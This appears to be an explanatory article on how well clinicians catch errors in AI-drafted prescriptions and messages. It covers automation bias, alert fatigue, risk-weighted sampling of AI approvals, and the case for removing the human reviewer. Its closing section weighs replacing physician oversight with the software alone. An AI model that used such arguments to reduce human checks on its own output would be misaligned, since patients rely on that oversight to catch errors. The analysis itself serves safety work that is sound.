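*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to approving a prescription. Thirty American pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched the prescribed drug. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8% if it gave only its verdict and 96.1% if it also displayed its uncertainty. When it wrongly advised approval, they rejected 76.7% with the verdict alone and 83.3% with the uncertainty displayed.

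Those last two percentages are weak evidence that displaying uncertainty helps. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions, and the groups differed by two. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because people who rarely find an error tend to stop looking hard for one. About a quarter of the bottles in the test were wrong, whereas Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors in practice at 1.5% of prescriptions.

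### Visible mistakes and missing questions

Physicians often approve drafts written by software, which is more like reviewing an AI renewal than diagnosing a written case is. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

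Other reviewers have caught errors much more reliably. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented statement about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review.

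The type of error probably explains part of the difference. An invented splint conflicts with the rest of the patient's record, so a careful reader can find it. *For the record* points out that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. For example, if renewal software never asks about pregnancy, the transcript has no incorrect sentence for the clinician to correct.

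In *A Theoretical Framework for Shared Reasoning Fragility in Clinician-Chatbot Interactions*, Giacobbe, Grossi and colleagues (2026) develop this concern for antibiotics. Older decision-support software usually gives advice after the clinician has done most of the thinking, but a clinician may consult a chatbot from the first symptom to the choice of drug. The chatbot's fluent answers could gradually change which possibilities the clinician considers. Giacobbe and colleagues call the resulting instability "shared reasoning fragility". Unlike automation bias, it could affect a clinician who stays engaged and makes every decision, and it could arise even when each of the chatbot's statements is true.

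In one example, a patient had *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, and ChatGPT 4 recommended continuing amoxicillin-clavulanate because it covers skin and lung infections. A specialist would know that the drug is not the best choice for this bacterium in the blood, but the reasoning sounds sensible and another physician might not see the problem. The plan also omitted a chest X-ray, although pneumonia was suspected but unconfirmed. In a fictional case, ChatGPT 4o's plan for severe pneumonia initially left out the question of antibiotic allergies, and the people who wrote the case did not immediately notice.

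Giacobbe and colleagues stress that the framework is purely theoretical and that their examples are not evidence for it. Nobody measured whether either conversation changed a clinician's decision. The researchers propose having clinicians think aloud while using a chatbot, and counting the tests and safety checks they leave out. Until someone does this, the safer conclusion is simply that reviewers often overlook omissions.

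### Medication alerts and false alarms

For decades, prescribing systems have warned clinicians about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and clinicians commonly override most of the warnings. Clinicians at Mayo Clinic likewise approved most of the renewal requests that had a red mark. Many warnings are false or unimportant, so overriding one is often the right decision.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. An alert catches nine of them but also appears on 20% of the safe ones, or 198. Only 4% of the 207 alerts are correct. A physician who dismisses every alert unread will be right 96% of the time and save a lot of work, but will let all nine dangerous prescriptions through. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, there would be about 29 alerts, and nearly a third would be correct, enough to make them worth reading.

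Marzi, Karacalı Tunç and Marzi (2026), in *Human Factors in AI-Driven Antimicrobial Stewardship*, give a similar explanation of why frequent alerts of little clinical value make clinicians less responsive to important ones. Alerts that interrupt work are especially likely to have this effect because they compete with the clinician's current task. The review recommends interrupting clinicians only in high-risk situations. An antibiotic service might interrupt the physician for signs of a kidney infection but display a preference between two suitable drugs without interrupting.

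Clinicians can ignore too many alerts and still follow some that are wrong, so false alarms can also cause errors directly. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists working alone correctly accepted 94.6% of properly filled bottles. They accepted 81.2% when the AI wrongly recommended rejection, or 86.2% if it also displayed its uncertainty. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

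### What a sample of approvals can catch

Utah's later phases replace full review with review of a sample. Suppose the software approves 1,000 requests a month, each approval has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and a physician reviews a random 100 of them. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one error is about 39%. On average, the software makes five wrong approvals a month, and the physician's sample includes one every two months.

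The 39% does not allow for errors that the physician reads but misses. If reviewers notice a share *d* of the errors they read, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

where *p* is the share of approvals that are wrong. In the experiment with drafted replies, physicians adequately corrected each error about 25% to 35% of the time. With *d* at 30%, the monthly chance of finding an error falls from 39% to 14%. The physician would need about seven months on average to find the first one, and by then the software would have made about 36 wrong approvals.

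Sampling approvals by risk makes better use of the same review hours. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 approvals are high-risk and 3% of those are wrong, while about 0.2% of the other 900 are wrong. The overall error rate is still about 1 in 200.

| How the physician uses 100 reviews | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance of at least one | Chance of noticing one if *d* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.5 | 39% | 14% |
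| 80 high-risk, 20 others | 2.4 | 92% | 52% |
| All 100 high-risk | 3.0 | 95% | 60% |

If requests are sorted correctly by risk, physicians will find the most errors by reviewing only the high-risk approvals. But they would then miss any new problem among the supposedly safe requests, so they should review some of those too, even though they will seldom find an error. The sorting should also use facts that do not depend on the software's confidence, such as the drug, the patient's age, a missing laboratory result or a second antibiotic course within three months. Otherwise, the software's high-confidence errors will end up in the group that physicians rarely review.

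A company that samples this way has to weight its results. In the mixed sample, 2.4% of the approvals are wrong, almost five times the true rate, because the physician deliberately read more of the high-risk ones. The overall error rate is 0.1 times the rate among high-risk approvals plus 0.9 times the rate among the others.

Even with the best sample, reviewers find errors only after the patient has the prescription. If physicians instead reviewed the same 100 high-risk requests before prescriptions were issued, and caught 30% of the errors, they would prevent 0.9 of the month's five errors. Reviewing the other 900 requests in advance would prevent another 0.6. At $5 a review, each error prevented would cost about $560 in the high-risk group and $7,500 in the rest.

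### Ways to make review count

Several changes might raise the share of errors that reviewers notice. The experiments have tested them unevenly:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewer records a decision before seeing the software's | Experiments disagree about accuracy |
| A separate signal of how reliable each recommendation is | Raised scores in one trial with planted errors |
| Planted test cases in routine work | Experiments use them to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
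| A limit on cases per hour | No direct test in these experiments |
| Reviewers independent of the company | No direct test in these experiments |
| Feedback on outcomes | Physicians can misread it |

Having reviewers record their own decision first ought to keep them from starting with the software's conclusion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order with 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial measures how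 much good advice helps more than how well either order protects against bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answer influenced the AI. When the physician answered first, the AI received that answer, and its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases they checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A service that wants two independent opinions has to collect each without revealing the other.

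*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments that also conflict. Physicians were more accurate when they committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, but veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely revised an answer once they had given it. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, 50 pharmacists' trust in the AI fell most when it challenged a correct decision. For Utah, the case for recording clinicians' decisions first is stronger than these results suggest, because doing so would also show how often clinicians agree with the software before they see its answer.

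The best-supported change is to give clinicians a second source of information about the recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistan trial, tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The test may overstate the benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the other models were unlikely to share them. When an error arises naturally, the other models may well make the same mistake and the signal would wrongly show green.

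A service could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting requests with known errors in their queues. If a reviewer caught 15 of 50 planted requests, the catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The system would have to stop these requests before they reached a pharmacy. Specialists should also agree that the planted errors are errors, which limits the choice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experienced physicians selected an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but this is a hypothesis.

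A limit on cases per hour addresses the workload and time pressure that Marzi and colleagues associate with automation bias, but more time alone is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, far longer than anyone will spend on a routine renewal, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

Using independent reviewers removes the financial reason to agree with the software, but the participants in these experiments generally had nothing to gain from its success and followed it anyway. Independence is therefore more useful for making the published figures credible than for catching errors. Reviewers also need the power to act. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent arguments that oversight requires knowledge, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. A physician who reads a prescription after the patient has finished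 the drug no longer has that opportunity.

Physicians can misinterpret feedback on outcomes, even though it seems the most natural way to learn. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients. Physicians could make the same mistake with unnecessary antibiotics, because a patient who takes one for a cold would have recovered anyway. Useful feedback would have to include patients who did not get the drug, as well as later test results and hospital visits.

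### The argument for removing the reviewer

If physicians miss most of the software's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right, patients might do better without that review. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial that made this argument prominent. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. A later trial on managing patients found that GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform the model alone.

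Better ways of working with the AI may close that gap. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh's trial, and their physicians scored close enough to the AI's 87% that the difference could be due to chance. But as with ePOCT+, people had already collected the relevant facts in all of these trials, so the model's scores overstate what it could do with only a patient's answers.

A study of ear images shows how hard it is to tell whether the clinician or the AI should make the final diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the two differed in 499 assessments. Clinicians were right 95.9% of the time when they then accepted the AI's answer, and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. These rates don't establish that automation would have been more accurate. The clinicians' final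 diagnoses were right in 412 of the 499 assessments, while always following the AI would have been right in between 379 and 450, depending on how often it was correct in the 71 assessments where the clinician rejected its answer and was wrong.

The value of reviewing prescriptions depends on both the errors that review prevents and the harm it causes. Suppose the software wrongly approves 5 of 1,000 renewals, and reviewers catch 30% of those errors but also needlessly hold up 2% of the good renewals. They would prevent 1.5 wrong approvals and delay about 20 patients, or about 13 delays for each error prevented. That is worthwhile for a blood thinner, where one wrong approval could cause a serious bleed and a short temporary supply can cover the delay. It may not be for an allergy tablet. If better review raised the catch rate to 80% without adding delays, there would be only five delays for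 each error prevented, and review would be worth keeping for many more drugs. A company that wants to remove its physicians should therefore compare the software alone with the best review it could reasonably provide, not with rushed review.
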